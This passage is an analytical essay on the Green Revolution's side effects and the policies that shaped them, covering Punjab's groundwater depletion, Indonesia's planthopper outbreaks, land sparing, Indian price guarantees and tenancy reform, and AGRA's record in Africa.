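Punjab gives farmers free electricity for their pumps, so a farmer gains from watering as long as it adds any rice, however deep the water is. If farmers paid for electricity, a falling water table would slow the pumping. Flooding a hectare to a depth of 10 centimetres takes 1,000 cubic metres of water. A pump that is 40 percent efficient uses about 200 kilowatt-hours to lift that water 30 metres and about 400 to lift it 60 metres. At 5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, the watering would cost 1,000 rupees from 30 metres and 2,000 from 60. If it added 1,500 rupees' worth of rice, the farmer would pay for it at 30 metres but not at 60.

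Charging for electricity would reduce the pumping but would not remove its external cost. A farmer who pumps less grows less rice, but he gets only a small part of the benefit because the water he leaves in the ground can flow to his neighbours' wells.

A falling water table hurts families with shallow wells first. A pump at ground level works by suction and can raise water only seven or eight metres. Once the water table drops below that, the owner has to drill deeper and buy a submersible pump, or buy water from someone who has one. A large farm can spread the cost of a deep well over many hectares, but a small farmer may have to borrow, as many did in the Tamil Nadu villages. NDTV reports that farmers in Punjab are digging deeper and that rising costs are adding to rural debt. People who farm there in thirty years will have to lift water from even deeper, and they have no say in how much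 is pumped today.

Officials measure the problem by comparing the groundwater people pump in a year with the amount they could take without running down the store. The Central Ground Water Board and the state government do this for each administrative block, and they class a block as over-exploited if the ratio is above 100 percent. Bajwa (2026), in *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110*, gives the latest figures. Punjab pumped 152 percent of the available amount in 2025–26, and irrigation used 95 percent of what it pumped. Of the state's 153 blocks, 110 were over-exploited. Figures from the Reserve Bank of India and NDTV allow a comparison with earlier years:

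| Assessment | Available (billion m³) | Pumped (billion m³) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.98 | 27.80 | 164% |
| 2024 | 17.63 | 27.66 | 157% |
| 2025 | 16.80 | 26.27 | 156% |
| 2026 | 17.29 | 26.32 | 152% |

The latest assessment links the improvement to canal water, and the state's governing party takes credit for it. Farmers who receive canal water need to pump less, and some of that water seeps into the aquifer. But pumping rose slightly between the last two assessments, and the ratio of pumping to available water fell only because officials raised their estimate of that supply. Punjab would have to pump about a third less to stop depleting its groundwater.

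Forecasts of when the wells will run dry are less reliable. *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* reports that groundwater is falling by 41.6 centimetres a year and will drop below 300 metres by 2039. At that rate it would fall only about seven metres by then, so the forecast must depend on some other assumption.

The GRACE satellites provide a check on groundwater loss that does not depend on official estimates of pumping. They detect small changes in gravity when a region gains or loses water, and researchers subtract changes in soil moisture, snow and surface water to find the change underground. *Summer Monsoon Drying Accelerates India's Groundwater Depletion Under Climate Change* combines this method with a hydrological model and estimates that north India lost 450 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2021. In the Indus basin, annual losses rose from the equivalent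 of 0.65 centimetres of water before 2015 to 2.16 centimetres afterwards, according to the Byrd Center's *Study Highlights Decline in Water Storage in the Indus Basin*.

Both figures cover much more than Punjab, and estimates vary with the area and method. Down To Earth's *Urbanisation and industries draining groundwater reserves in 5 Indian states* gives a loss of only 64.6 cubic kilometres over two decades for hotspots in the north and north-west. Farmers caused only part of the decline. Summer monsoon rain in north India fell by about 8 percent between 1951 and 2021, which left less water to refill the aquifers, and warmer winters increased the need for irrigation.

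India could probably have grown the same amount of rice without depleting Punjab's aquifers. The country pumps about 60 percent of the groundwater available each year, and the rainier rice-growing states of Odisha and West Bengal pump less than half of theirs. Growing more rice in those two states would have been hard in the late 1960s because IR8 did not suit India's monsoon areas, but later varieties did. In Punjab, which is dry, the new seeds made it possible to grow rice after wheat, and free electricity and guaranteed grain prices kept the rice profitable long after the water began to run short.

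Punjab has tried to save groundwater by banning early rice transplanting, so that farmers flood their fields closer to the monsoon. This delays the rice harvest and leaves less time to clear the fields for wheat, and the quickest way to clear them is to burn the straw. *Long term influence of groundwater preservation policy on stubble burning* examines the policy's effect on air pollution in north-west India. If the ban has led to more smoke, it has partly replaced groundwater depletion with air pollution.

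### Fertiliser, soil and local varieties

World food production doubled in the 35 years to the late 1990s, while nitrogen fertiliser use rose almost sevenfold. *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* cites the ecologist David Tilman for these figures. On average, each tonne of food therefore took more than three times as much nitrogen as before. The totals include rich countries, so the Green Revolution accounts for only part of the increase.

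Crops do not absorb all of this nitrogen, and some washes into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria decompose them and use up oxygen that fish need, a process called eutrophication. The people harmed include those who fish downstream and the families of infants whose deaths Brainerd and Menon linked to farm chemicals in the water.

Too much nitrogen can also leave the soil short of other nutrients. Crops need phosphorus, potassium and small amounts of metals such as zinc. A farmer who adds only nitrogen gets larger harvests at first, but larger harvests take more of the other nutrients from the soil, until a shortage of one limits growth. Adding more nitrogen then produces little extra grain and a lot of runoff. Subsidies that make nitrogen cheap relative to other nutrients encourage farmers to apply too much of it.

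A study of Punjab found that the soil lost organic matter and the water from tube wells got worse as farming intensified (cited in Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues, 2025, *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*). Farmers who own their land bear much of the soil damage themselves, so only part of it is an external cost.

The loss of local varieties is harder to value. Farmers had selected these varieties, called landraces, over many generations to suit local soils and tastes and to withstand local pests. As improved varieties spread, the area under landraces fell from 156 million hectares to 19 million in Asia, but only from 32 million to 29 million in Africa, according to *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*. A farmer who switches gets a larger harvest, but the loss may harm a breeder decades later who needs a gene from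 the lost variety, or it may harm neighbours if a pest spreads easily through fields of similar plants.

Indonesia's new rice varieties were closely related. Three-quarters of them could be traced to the same maternal parent, according to *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015). Seed banks such as IRRI's preserve many landraces, but stored seeds do not keep adapting to new pests. Some farmers keep old varieties alongside new ones. In highland Nepal, three modern rice varieties that farmers helped breed covered up to 60 percent of the land within eight years. The farmers gave up seven landraces but kept growing others, which met needs the new varieties did not.

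### Pesticides and planthoppers in Indonesia

Farmers who sprayed their rice could end up with more pests than before. The brown planthopper is an insect about three millimetres long that sucks sap from rice plants and, in large numbers, kills them. Before the Green Revolution, it was such a minor pest that the two main textbooks on Asian rice pests from the 1960s had no picture of it.

Thorburn explains that in an unsprayed field, spiders, water striders and young dragonflies feed early in the season on insects that live on plankton and rotting matter, so predators are already plentiful when pests multiply. Insecticide kills the predators along with many of the planthoppers. But planthoppers lay their eggs inside the leaf sheath, where the spray does not reach, and the young hatch into a field with few predators.

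A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes about 22 days. Suppose each female lays 300 eggs and half the survivors are female. If predators leave 1 percent alive, each female has an average of 1.5 surviving daughters and about three female descendants in the third generation. If 10 percent survive because the predators are dead, she has 15 surviving daughters and over 3,000 female descendants in the third generation.

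The new seeds contributed to the outbreaks, because densely planted and heavily fertilised rice suits planthoppers. Government policy made the outbreaks much worse. Indonesian farmers who bought seed on credit had to accept the whole package, including pesticides, and officials told them to spray on fixed dates. Pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to over $150 million in the mid-1980s.

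Breeders produced varieties that resisted planthoppers, but the insects soon adapted. In Indonesia in 1977, the resistance of the variety IR26 broke down within three months, according to India Environment Portal's *Tarnished terrain*. Spraying sped up this adaptation by killing the planthoppers' predators, which let the few planthoppers that could feed on a resistant variety multiply faster.

Indonesia became self-sufficient in rice in 1984, but planthoppers destroyed about 275,000 hectares of the crop over two seasons in 1985 and 1986. To avoid embarrassing their superiors, officials at each level of the bureaucracy reduced the losses they reported. The extent of the damage became clear only after farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother, which led to an independent investigation. Scientists then took matchboxes of insects and spiders to Suharto's office to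 show him how predators control pests.

Later in 1986, Suharto banned 57 pesticide formulations for rice, began to phase out the subsidies and made integrated pest management national policy. Under this approach, farmers protect natural predators and spray only when they find a pest that requires it. In *Instruksi Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 3 Tahun 1986* (1986), he justified the changes as protecting the country's self-sufficiency in rice. The fall in oil prices that year had also strained the budget, making the subsidies harder to afford.

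Pesticide applications halved while rice production grew by three million tons over four years, according to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. We can't conclude that the ban raised yields, because the weather and other farming practices may have changed too. But the country did not need as much spraying as before to grow more rice.

The evidence from individual farms is similar. The government's first training programme used up its budget in seven months and reached fewer than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it had aimed for. From 1989, with American funding, Indonesia set up field schools in which groups of about 25 farmers met weekly throughout a season. They often compared a plot sprayed according to official guidelines with one they managed by checking for pests and predators. Farmers who attended cut their spraying from 2.8 times a season to less than once, and their yields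 were slightly higher than those of other farmers. Better farmers may have been keener to attend, so the schools may not have caused the difference in yields. Still, such a large cut should have reduced harvests if the insecticides had been doing much good.

The progress did not last. Ministers reconsidered the ban after an outbreak of another pest, the white stemborer, the journalist Elizabeth Pisani reported at the time. The national programme ended in 1999, and companies marketed pesticides aggressively in the countryside. By 2015, Thorburn writes, rice farmers were using more pesticide than ever and planthoppers were again devastating important rice areas. His evidence for these later years comes mainly from interviews and small local surveys, so the scale of the relapse is uncertain.

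### Did higher yields save forests?

Defenders of the Green Revolution reply that it kept farmers from ploughing up a great deal of wild land. This effect is called land sparing: higher yields meet demand from less farmland, which saves forest and grassland. According to *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, cereal production tripled while the land under cultivation grew by only 30 percent. At the old yields, tripling production would have required 200 percent more land, so by this simple calculation higher yields spared an area about 1.7 times the size of the original farmland.

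The argument depends on four premises:

1. The new seeds caused the rise in yields.
2. Without them, people would have eaten about as much, and farmers would have ploughed more land to grow it.
3. The extra land would have come from forest or grassland.
4. Higher yields did not lead farmers to clear more land than they otherwise would have.

The comparison of crops with and without new seed is good evidence that the seeds raised yields, though fertiliser accounted for part of the increase. Without the seeds, food would have cost more, so people would have bought less of it. Higher prices would also have given farmers a reason to get more from their existing fields, for example by irrigating them. Both responses would have reduced the need for extra farmland, so the seeds spared less land than the higher yields alone would suggest.

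Economic models that include these responses give much smaller figures than the simple calculation. Stevenson and colleagues (2013) used a model of the 2004 world economy and estimated that the new varieties spared 18 to 27 million hectares worldwide. Baldos and colleagues estimated 16 million hectares for 1961 to 2015, with a range of 12 to 21 million. They modelled farmland in squares roughly 27 kilometres across, used newer data on more crops, and excluded yield gains from extra fertiliser. Sixteen million hectares is about three times the area of Indian Punjab, but only about 1 percent of the world's cropland.

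The two estimates are fairly close, but neither is precise. In Baldos and colleagues' model, the improved varieties lowered world crop prices by only 1.7 percent. In Evenson and Gollin's model, prices would have been at least 35 percent higher without the gains from breeding. The models cover different crops and periods. But much of the land sparing happens through lower prices, so such a large disagreement about prices casts doubt on the number of hectares spared.

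Historical records also suggest that the seeds spared land. Gollin and colleagues found that in countries that gained more from the new seeds, land under food crops grew less than it otherwise would have. The effect on total cropland was smaller, because better wheat does not reduce the land needed for cotton or tobacco. Their comparison does not rely on a model of world markets but, as with incomes, it leaves out effects through world prices.

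The value of spared land depends on where it is. Baldos and colleagues estimate that Southeast Asia had 11 percent of the spared land but over a quarter of the avoided carbon emissions, because its forests store so much carbon. Worldwide, they put the avoided emissions at 5.35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly five weeks of current greenhouse gas emissions. They also estimate that the spared land saved about 1,000 threatened species from extinction, most of them plants. That number is very uncertain, and it does not subtract any species lost to fertiliser and pesticides.

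Higher yields can also draw more land into farming. Leaving costs aside, a farmer's income per hectare is the price of the crop multiplied by the yield. Suppose a new seed raises yields by 20 percent and the price falls by 5 percent. Income per hectare rises by 14 percent (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14), so it pays to clear more land. If the price falls by 30 percent, income per hectare falls by 16 percent (1.20 × 0.70 = 0.84), and farmers abandon their worst fields. Farmers elsewhere who lack the seed earn less per hectare in both cases, so they have a reason to farm less land.

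Farmland is most likely to expand where there is spare land to clear and farmers sell to a market so large that their own harvests barely affect the price. Brazil had spare land and a growing export crop in soybeans. Its planted area rose from 28.7 million hectares in 1960 to 59.8 million in 2006, according to *The Brazilian Green Revolution*. New varieties, cheap credit and machinery all encouraged farmers to expand. Land sparing is more likely with staple foods such as rice, because people don't eat much more of them when they become cheaper.

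Baldos and colleagues found that farmers generally cleared more land in the places that gained most from improved varieties, especially in southern South America and eastern Africa. Farmers cleared less elsewhere, including in Europe and North America, because prices fell. In sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, the land spared exceeded the extra land cleared by 2.7 million hectares.

Much of the spared land was therefore far from the places where farmers were depleting aquifers and polluting rivers. Saving forest in Southeast Asia is a benefit, but it does not help a Punjabi farmer whose well has run dry. It is also a poor excuse for damage that governments could have prevented without losing the harvest, as Indonesia showed when it cut its spraying.

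## Which government policies shaped the outcome

Indonesia cut its pesticide spraying by changing its policy rather than its seed. Accompanying policies are public measures, such as irrigation, price guarantees, subsidies and land reform, that change what a technology does and for whom. Some helped the new seeds spread, some changed who gained, and some made the damage worse. India's guaranteed price for rice did all three. It encouraged farmers to plant the new varieties, moved income from people who bought grain to people who sold it, and kept farmers in Punjab growing a water-intensive crop on dry land.

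To find out whether a policy changed the result, we need to compare places that had the same seed but different policies. This is difficult because governments tended to introduce several policies at once, in places where they already expected good harvests. Punjab had a large new dam in 1963, and within a few years it also had the new wheat, cheap fertiliser, cheap power, a price guarantee and new agricultural research. We cannot tell from its harvests alone how much each of these contributed.

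### Seed that farmers could copy

The international centres gave their varieties to national breeding programmes, and farmers could save part of the harvest as seed or sell it to a neighbour. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so saved seed grows into plants much like the parents. Hybrid maize does not breed true, so its growers have to buy fresh seed every year to keep the full yield.

Wheat seed could be copied freely by replanting the harvest, so a small amount could soon sow a large area. Pakistan imported 42,000 tonnes of wheat seed in 1967, enough to sow 420,000 hectares at about 100 kilograms per hectare. If each hectare yielded 2.5 tonnes, the harvest would be just over a million tonnes. Used entirely as seed, that would sow more than 10 million hectares, more land than Pakistan had under wheat. A company that owned the varieties and banned copying could have charged for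 seed every season.

A company would have had little reason to breed wheat that farmers could copy for free, so releasing the seed freely depended on public and charitable money. Nobody seems to have compared places where farmers could copy the new seeds with places where they could not, so it is unknown how much difference copying made. Small farmers caught up quickly, which fits the idea that free seed helped them. But seed was a small part of the cost of growing the new varieties, and free seed was of little use to farmers who could not pay for fertiliser and water.

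### Irrigation, credit and advice

West Bengal offers better evidence on these other inputs. In 1982, farmers there grew high-yielding varieties on less than 10 percent of the rice land. By 1995 the share was 66 percent, yields were two and a half times as high, and real farm wages had risen by 66 percent. Some researchers credited the state government, which registered tenants, gave land to the poor and handed local programmes to elected village councils. Others credited the farmers who had paid for their own wells.

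Bardhan, Mookherjee and Kumar (2012), in *State-led or market-led green revolution*, followed a sample of farms through these years and argued that the two explanations were connected. Registration let tenants keep more of the crop, so they had more reason to buy water for it. The few wealthy villagers who sold groundwater then invested in more wells and pumps, and the price of water fell for everyone. When the share of a village's land under registered tenants rose by one percentage point, farms' water costs fell by about 1.6 percent. Cheaper water raised the value that other farms produced per acre by about 0.4 percent.

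This account explains how a reform can help farmers who are not tenants, but the effect is small. Between 1978 and 1998, the share of land farmed by registered tenants rose from 2.4 to 6.1 percent in the sample villages. If each percentage point raised the productivity of other farms by 0.4 percent, their total gain would be about 1.5 percent, in a period when rice yields more than doubled.

The village councils had a much larger effect when they handed out "minikits", packets of subsidised seed and fertiliser, which Bardhan and colleagues treat partly as a way of teaching farmers about the new varieties. Registered tenants could also get bank loans more easily. The councils may have sent more kits to villages that were about to do well anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each council's efforts from wider political and economic conditions, though those conditions could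 have affected farms in other ways.

The seeds had also improved. IR8 had done badly in monsoon areas such as West Bengal, so unsuitable seeds as well as failures of policy contributed to the slow start before 1982. Comparing West Bengal before and after its reforms therefore mixes the effects of the reforms with those of better seeds. Comparing villages within the state avoids most of this problem, since better varieties became available to all of them.

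### Guaranteed prices and cheap grain

India began guaranteeing prices in 1966–67, first for wheat and later for rice and other grains. A new public agency, the Food Corporation of India, offered to buy grain at a minimum support price that the government set in advance. Farmers could sell elsewhere for a better price. The government then sold grain cheaply to consumers through its public distribution system and paid the difference. According to GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, the guarantee accompanied the seeds because bumper harvests would otherwise have pushed prices down.

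The earlier rice example shows how such a scheme divides the gains. A new seed raised the harvest from 100 tonnes to 110, and the price fell from $100 a tonne to $82.64. To hold the price at $100, the government must buy the extra 10 tonnes for $1,000. If it sells them at $50 a tonne to poor families who would not otherwise have bought them, those families eat more and taxpayers lose $500. But other buyers pay $10,000 for the remaining 100 tonnes, instead of the $8,264 they would have paid without the scheme.

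A price guarantee could hurt a poor family that bought its grain in the market and couldn't get the government's cheap grain. Who gained depended on how much grain the government bought and who could buy it from the government cheaply.

The price guarantee's effect on harvests is harder to measure. In *Growing Democracy*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Ritajyoti Bandyopadhyay calls the guarantee the real trigger of India's Green Revolution and points out that Punjab's grain output grew more than twice as fast as the country's between 1966 and 1986. But Punjab also had unusually good irrigation, and it had declared itself a food-surplus state in 1950, long before the guarantee or the new wheat. Farmers would plausibly have bought less fertiliser if they had feared a collapse in prices, but this comparison does not show how much less.

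The purchases also did not reliably feed the poor. Critics complain that the Food Corporation stockpiles and wastes millions of tons of grain a year. Bandyopadhyay defends the guarantee but accepts that poor distribution has left hungry people without grain that the country already has. About 14 percent of Indians were undernourished when he wrote. India was more successful at buying grain from farmers than at getting it to people who couldn't afford it.

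### Land and tenancy reform

Many defenders of the Green Revolution say that land reform helped make it possible. When India and Pakistan separated in 1947, millions of Muslims left eastern Punjab and millions of Hindus and Sikhs arrived. Officials divided the abandoned farms among the refugees, taking into account both area and fertility. Former landlords received smaller plots than they had left behind, and many had to farm the land themselves. By the mid-1960s, Punjab had many owner-farmers with enough land to justify digging a well.

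Few other states could hand out land whose owners had fled. According to Bandyopadhyay, tenancy in India fell from 60 to 25 percent within a decade of independence. This drop is not clear evidence of success, because tenancy falls both when tenants buy their fields and when landlords who fear the new laws evict them.

A law meant to protect tenants can help some and hurt others. Suppose a landlord collects 500 rupees a year in rent from each of two fields. One tenant can borrow, and offers a price that would earn the landlord 400 rupees a year if he invested it elsewhere. The landlord refuses. If a new law then caps the rent at 300 rupees, he does better by selling, and the tenant becomes an owner. The other tenant cannot get a loan, so the landlord sells the field to someone else, and the tenant has to look for work as a labourer.

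Besley, Leight and colleagues found this pattern in southern India (*The Regulation of Land Markets*, 2012). In 1956 the government redrew the southern states along language lines, which put some neighbouring areas with similar languages and histories in different states. Those states then passed different numbers of tenancy laws. In 2002, about thirty years after most of the reforms, the researchers surveyed 522 villages on both sides of the new borders.

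Villages with more reforms had more equal landholdings. With the average number of reforms, a village in the middle of the inequality ranking would fall to the 35th percentile. Middle-caste households gained most of the land that upper castes gave up, and were 10 percentage points more likely to live mainly from their own farms. But among Dalits and tribal households, the landless share was about 13 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 50 percent. Farm wages were nearly 50 percent higher, but these households seem to have been worse off overall, judging by what they owned.

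The study also checked whether other state policies could explain the losses. States with more tenancy reform gave Dalit and tribal households more help with building houses and toilets, which should have made those households look better off. Laws that capped landholdings or abolished revenue-collecting landlords did not reduce inequality in these villages, perhaps because owners found ways around them.

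The main weakness of this evidence is that only four states passed the laws. When the researchers account for this, the chance of seeing such results if the laws had no effect rises to as much as 15 percent for some results. Kerala also passed far more tenancy laws after 1956 than its neighbours, so the estimates partly compare Kerala with the other states. Kerala's strong unions or the money sent home by its many emigrants could also have raised wages there. The published version, *Long-run impacts of land regulation* (2015), keeps the main conclusions: more middle-caste landowners, more low-caste labourers and higher wages.

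Tenancy reform probably changed who owned the land where the new seeds grew. It helped tenants who were already close to buying a farm. To help the poorest tenants too, governments would have had to give them credit or land as well as a legal limit on their rent.

### How farmers came to defend the subsidies

A temporary subsidy is hard to withdraw once people have built their businesses around it. A farmer who expects free power and a guaranteed price for rice borrows to drill a deep well and buys machinery for rice. If the government removes the support, the farmer still has the debt. Each farmer has a great deal to lose, while the burden of keeping the policy is spread over millions of taxpayers and people who will need the groundwater later. So farmers organise to keep the subsidy and face little organised opposition.

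The new seeds strengthened this effect because they made farmers both richer and more dependent on the state. To study how this changed Indian politics, Dasgupta (2018), in *Technological Change and Political Turnover*, matched data on the spread of the seeds to more than 20,000 local election races between 1957 and 1987. He estimated the seeds' effect using the timing of their arrival and each district's suitability for them. Where the seeds spread, farmers' parties gained votes and the Congress party lost them. Congress had governed India without interruption since independence, and its leaders came mostly from cities and upper castes.

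Higher farm incomes do not fully explain the effect on elections. In ThePrint's extract from the article, *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party's decline in India*, Dasgupta notes that good rains also made rural people richer but did not have the same electoral effect. Unlike rain, the new varieties required fertiliser, electricity and credit, and governments controlled the supply and price of all three. Larger harvests also lowered market prices, so the official price mattered more. Farmers of middle caste and wealth, roughly 30 percent of the population, now had good reason to want a say in government.

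Chadha (2013), in *Technological Change and Political Mobilization*, found a similar pattern in Uttar Pradesh, where a new peasant party gained most in the districts that the Green Revolution had affected most. Votes also became less scattered among parties, even as elections became more competitive.

Congress also lost elections for reasons other than the seeds. Its 1967 defeat in Punjab, which Bandyopadhyay cites, came only a year after India first imported the new wheat in bulk, too soon for the seeds to have been the main cause. Congress lost its first national election in 1977, after nearly two years of emergency rule that had made it especially unpopular in the north, where much of the wheat grew. Dasgupta reduces this problem by studying many elections over thirty years, but his results also include the effects of anything else that changed in suitable districts after 1966, including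 the subsidies.

Farmers soon used their new influence. The share of members of India's lower house with a farming background rose from about 22 percent in the 1950s to nearly 50 percent in the late 1990s. The Akali Dal, a party with strong support among Punjab's farmers, persuaded the national price commission to freeze the purchase price of grain for five years instead of lowering it. Successive governments were also reluctant to tax farmers.

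Large landowners gained most from cheap inputs and high guaranteed prices, since they used more fertiliser and sold more grain. But they needed other villagers' votes, and subsidies were one of the few causes that large and small farmers could share. A small farmer who gained little from the price guarantee might still vote to keep it, because nothing else protected him from a bad year in the market.

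In September 2020, India's parliament passed three farm laws. They let traders buy crops outside the regulated markets without paying market fees, set rules for contracts between farmers and companies, and loosened the limits on how much food traders could store. The laws did not abolish the guaranteed price, but many farmers in Punjab and Haryana feared that private trade would draw business away from the markets where the state bought their grain, and that the state would then buy less. They camped on the edges of Delhi for a year, and the government repealed the laws in November 2021.

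Since then, organised farmers have asked for a law that guarantees the support price, which would give them more than the old system did. In March 2025, police cleared camps that farmers had kept for over a year on Punjab's border with Haryana, but the protests continued elsewhere. Prokerala's *Farmers assemble for weeklong protest at Chandigarh's entry point, demanding crop MSP* (2026) describes hundreds of Punjabi farmers who blocked a main road in September 2026 to demand guaranteed prices for all crops. According to Prabhasakshi's *किसान आंदोलन से 2027 चुनाव तक* (2026), an article on the coming state election in Punjab, the government had still not settled the question at the end of November and a committee's report was pending.

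Meeting these demands would not necessarily make the damage worse. India's government buys far more wheat and rice than other crops, and an official price for lentils does little for farmers if nobody buys at that price. The Pioneer's *Farmers breach barricades, march within 1km of Madhya Pradesh CM's residence* (2026) reports that farmers marched in July 2026 to demand that the state buy their whole summer crop of moong, a small green pulse. Reliable purchases of pulses could make it easier for farmers to give up rice, but they would cost a lot, and farmers would have little reason to switch if rice remained just as profitable.

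### The same seed under different institutions

Some people conclude that policy rather than the seed decided who gained. A good way to test this is to compare places that could get the same seed but had different institutions. India is useful for this comparison because the British collected land tax through landlords in some districts and from farmers or whole villages in others. India abolished these systems after independence.

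In *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, Banerjee and Iyer (2005) compared 166 districts. Between 1956 and 1965, crop yields were about 7 percent higher in districts without landlords than in landlord districts, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. After 1965, when the new seeds arrived, the gap was about 22 percent. Farmers in the districts without landlords had planted a larger share of their wheat and rice land with high-yielding varieties and used much more fertiliser. Among 35 neighbouring districts with different histories, yields still differed by about 15 percent.

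After 1965, states dominated by landlord districts spent 29 rupees per person on development, compared with 49 in other states. This may partly explain why farmers in landlord districts used less of the new rice and wheat. When Banerjee and Iyer accounted for this spending, the gap in the use of new rice fell from 8 percentage points to 1. The gap for new wheat shrank by only a third, and the gap in overall yields did not shrink at all, so the difference in spending does not explain why landlord districts had poorer harvests.

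Later research casts doubt on whether the gap began with the seeds. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that areas without landlords were already doing better before independence. Banerjee and Iyer also count the Central Provinces, much of which is now Madhya Pradesh, as landlord territory. Historical records point to a mixed system there, and the evidence of a landlord effect on farming disappears once the region is reclassified to reflect this. However, Vigyan (2019), in *The impact of geography and institutions on Indian economic development*, compared villages close to an old boundary between the two systems and found less irrigation and lower literacy on the landlord side. Colonial landlords probably did lasting harm, but the 22 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much they reduced the benefit of the seeds.

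If institutions matter, better policy should be able to close the gap between districts with and without landlords. In *The Colonial Legacy in India* (2024), Iyer and Weir extended the data to 2011 and found that the differences in irrigation and the use of new wheat and rice had mostly disappeared. But the fertiliser gap had more than doubled, and yields were still about 20 percent higher in districts without landlords. They suggest that irrigation programmes worked because they targeted places that lacked water, while the fertiliser subsidy was open to everyone and richer states collected more of it.

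The dates don't fit that reading well, though it is a sensible one. The main irrigation programme they cite began in 1997, but their own estimates show the irrigation gap closing in the early 1990s. Private wells may have accounted for much of that change, as they did in West Bengal. The fertiliser result supports their argument better, since a subsidy that pays more to people who already buy more is unlikely to help others catch up.

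These comparisons also have limits that better data would not remove. Every district in India faced the same national policy on grain prices, so comparing districts reveals little about what would have happened without a price guarantee. Former landlord districts differ from others in caste, schooling and crime as well as land records, and all of these may affect farming. Average yields show which districts gained but not who gained within them.

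It may not make sense to ask how much of the gain came from the seed and how much from policy. Suppose new seed alone would raise a harvest by 10 percent, irrigation alone by 15 percent, and the two together by 60 percent. The new seed then adds 10 percentage points on dry fields and 45 on fields that already have irrigation. Both figures are correct, because each input makes the other more useful.

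Policy was therefore not the only thing that decided who gained. No land law or price guarantee could have given sorghum growers in 1970 varieties that breeders did not produce until the 1980s. Policy made more difference to farmers for whom a suitable seed existed. Credit and water helped determine how soon they could plant it, and grain purchases affected how much they earned. Landless labourers had the least to gain from most of these policies, because cheaper inputs and higher crop prices first benefit people with crops to sell.

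## What happened when the approach was tried again in Africa

Few farmers in sub-Saharan Africa planted the first high-yielding varieties. In 2006 the Gates and Rockefeller Foundations committed $150 million to found the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA). AGRA has since received well over $1.5 billion, about two-thirds of it from the Gates Foundation, according to SAFCEI's *Twenty years on, 55 million more people go hungry*, a statement by a network of African faith groups that oppose the programme.

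AGRA aimed to double the yields and incomes of 30 million small farming households by 2020, and to halve food insecurity. Doubling yields in 14 years takes growth of about 5 percent a year. Gollin and colleagues estimate that the new seeds of the first Green Revolution, which AGRA hoped to repeat, raised wheat and maize yields by about 1.4 percent a year relative to other crops. That is an average over whole countries, and farmers in a well-run programme might gain faster, but AGRA was still promising much more than the first Green Revolution had delivered.

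### Seeds, shops and subsidies

AGRA adapted the Asian programme for Africa. It described its purpose as a "uniquely African" green revolution (AGRA, 2020) and paid for breeding within Africa instead of relying on imported varieties. Its account of its first fifteen years (AGRA, 2022) lists 680 new varieties, two-thirds of them on the market, and 110 local seed companies. AGRA also helped set up 35,000 small shops that sold seed and fertiliser close to farmers. Later it trained 33,000 village advisers, local farmers who grew demonstration plots and put their neighbours in touch with the shops. Its consultants helped governments rewrite seed laws and other farm policies.

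Governments paid for much of the farmers' seed and fertiliser through subsidies, while AGRA paid for none. The agricultural policy researcher Timothy Wise cites an estimate that these subsidies cost more than $1 billion a year. AGRA's budget averaged $67 million a year up to 2021. By 2022 input subsidies took 60 percent of Malawi's agriculture budget and over 70 percent of Zambia's, the writer Raj Patel reports in GMWatch's *The rent on the moral high ground*. He argues that the foundations' grants made this way of farming respectable and left African governments to pay for it. But Malawi and Zambia were subsidising fertiliser before AGRA existed, so AGRA can at most have encouraged them to continue.

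AGRA itself has doubts about the subsidies. Patel quotes its 2024 policy briefs, which warn that subsidies can crowd out spending on research and advice. The briefs also describe inputs failing to reach the intended recipients in Malawi and well-connected people capturing them in Tanzania.

### Yields before and after 2006

*Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution* (Wise, 2026), the best-known assessment, updates a paper Wise wrote in 2020. He used UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures to compare averages for 2004–06 and 2022–24 in the 13 countries where AGRA concentrated its work. To avoid judging by one crop, he combined the yields of the main staples into an index, weighted by the land under each.

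The index rose by 25 percent in 18 years, or 1.2 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent a year in the 12 years before AGRA. Maize yields rose by 40 percent, but millet yields fell by 17 percent. Maize production rose by 139 percent, mostly because farmers planted 71 percent more land with maize. Farmers in the 13 countries now harvest 46 percent more cropland than before AGRA, although they were supposed to grow more food on the land they already had.

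Wise's comparison shows that staple yields did not grow faster under AGRA than before, although they needed to grow about four times as fast. Critics often repeat that yields grew more slowly, but the difference is too small to mean much. Yields rose by 25 percent, and at the old rate they would have risen by 26. The data are nowhere near that accurate. For Zambia's cassava harvest in 2018, the UN figure is four times the one from a national survey.

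Average yields can also understate progress when farmers clear new land. Suppose a district has 100 hectares that yield one tonne each, and better seed raises this to 1.4 tonnes, a 40 percent gain. If farmers then clear 46 hectares of poorer land that yields 0.7 tonnes per hectare, the district's average yield rises by only 18 percent. Land clearing could therefore partly excuse the seed for a small rise in average yields, but it would still count against a programme that promised to spare land.

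AGRA dismissed Wise's 2020 paper as unfounded and complained that he had not asked it to comment. Wise replied that he had used national data because AGRA refused to give him its own. He wrote in an account published by IATP that AGRA also complained to Tufts University, where he is a research fellow, and that the university found his work met academic standards. The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, which campaigns against AGRA, provided funding for the 2026 update. Wise's figures come from public data that anyone can check, so the funding is more of a reason to be careful with his interpretation than with his numbers.

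### Comparing farmers inside and outside the programme

AGRA's funders commissioned an evaluation that comes closer to measuring the programme's effect. Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues (2021) assessed the years from 2017 for the research firm Mathematica in *Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation*. In four countries they used difference-in-differences to compare districts where AGRA worked directly with farmers with districts where it did not. In three countries they matched farmers in the programme with similar farmers nearby. They also interviewed officials, traders and farmers.

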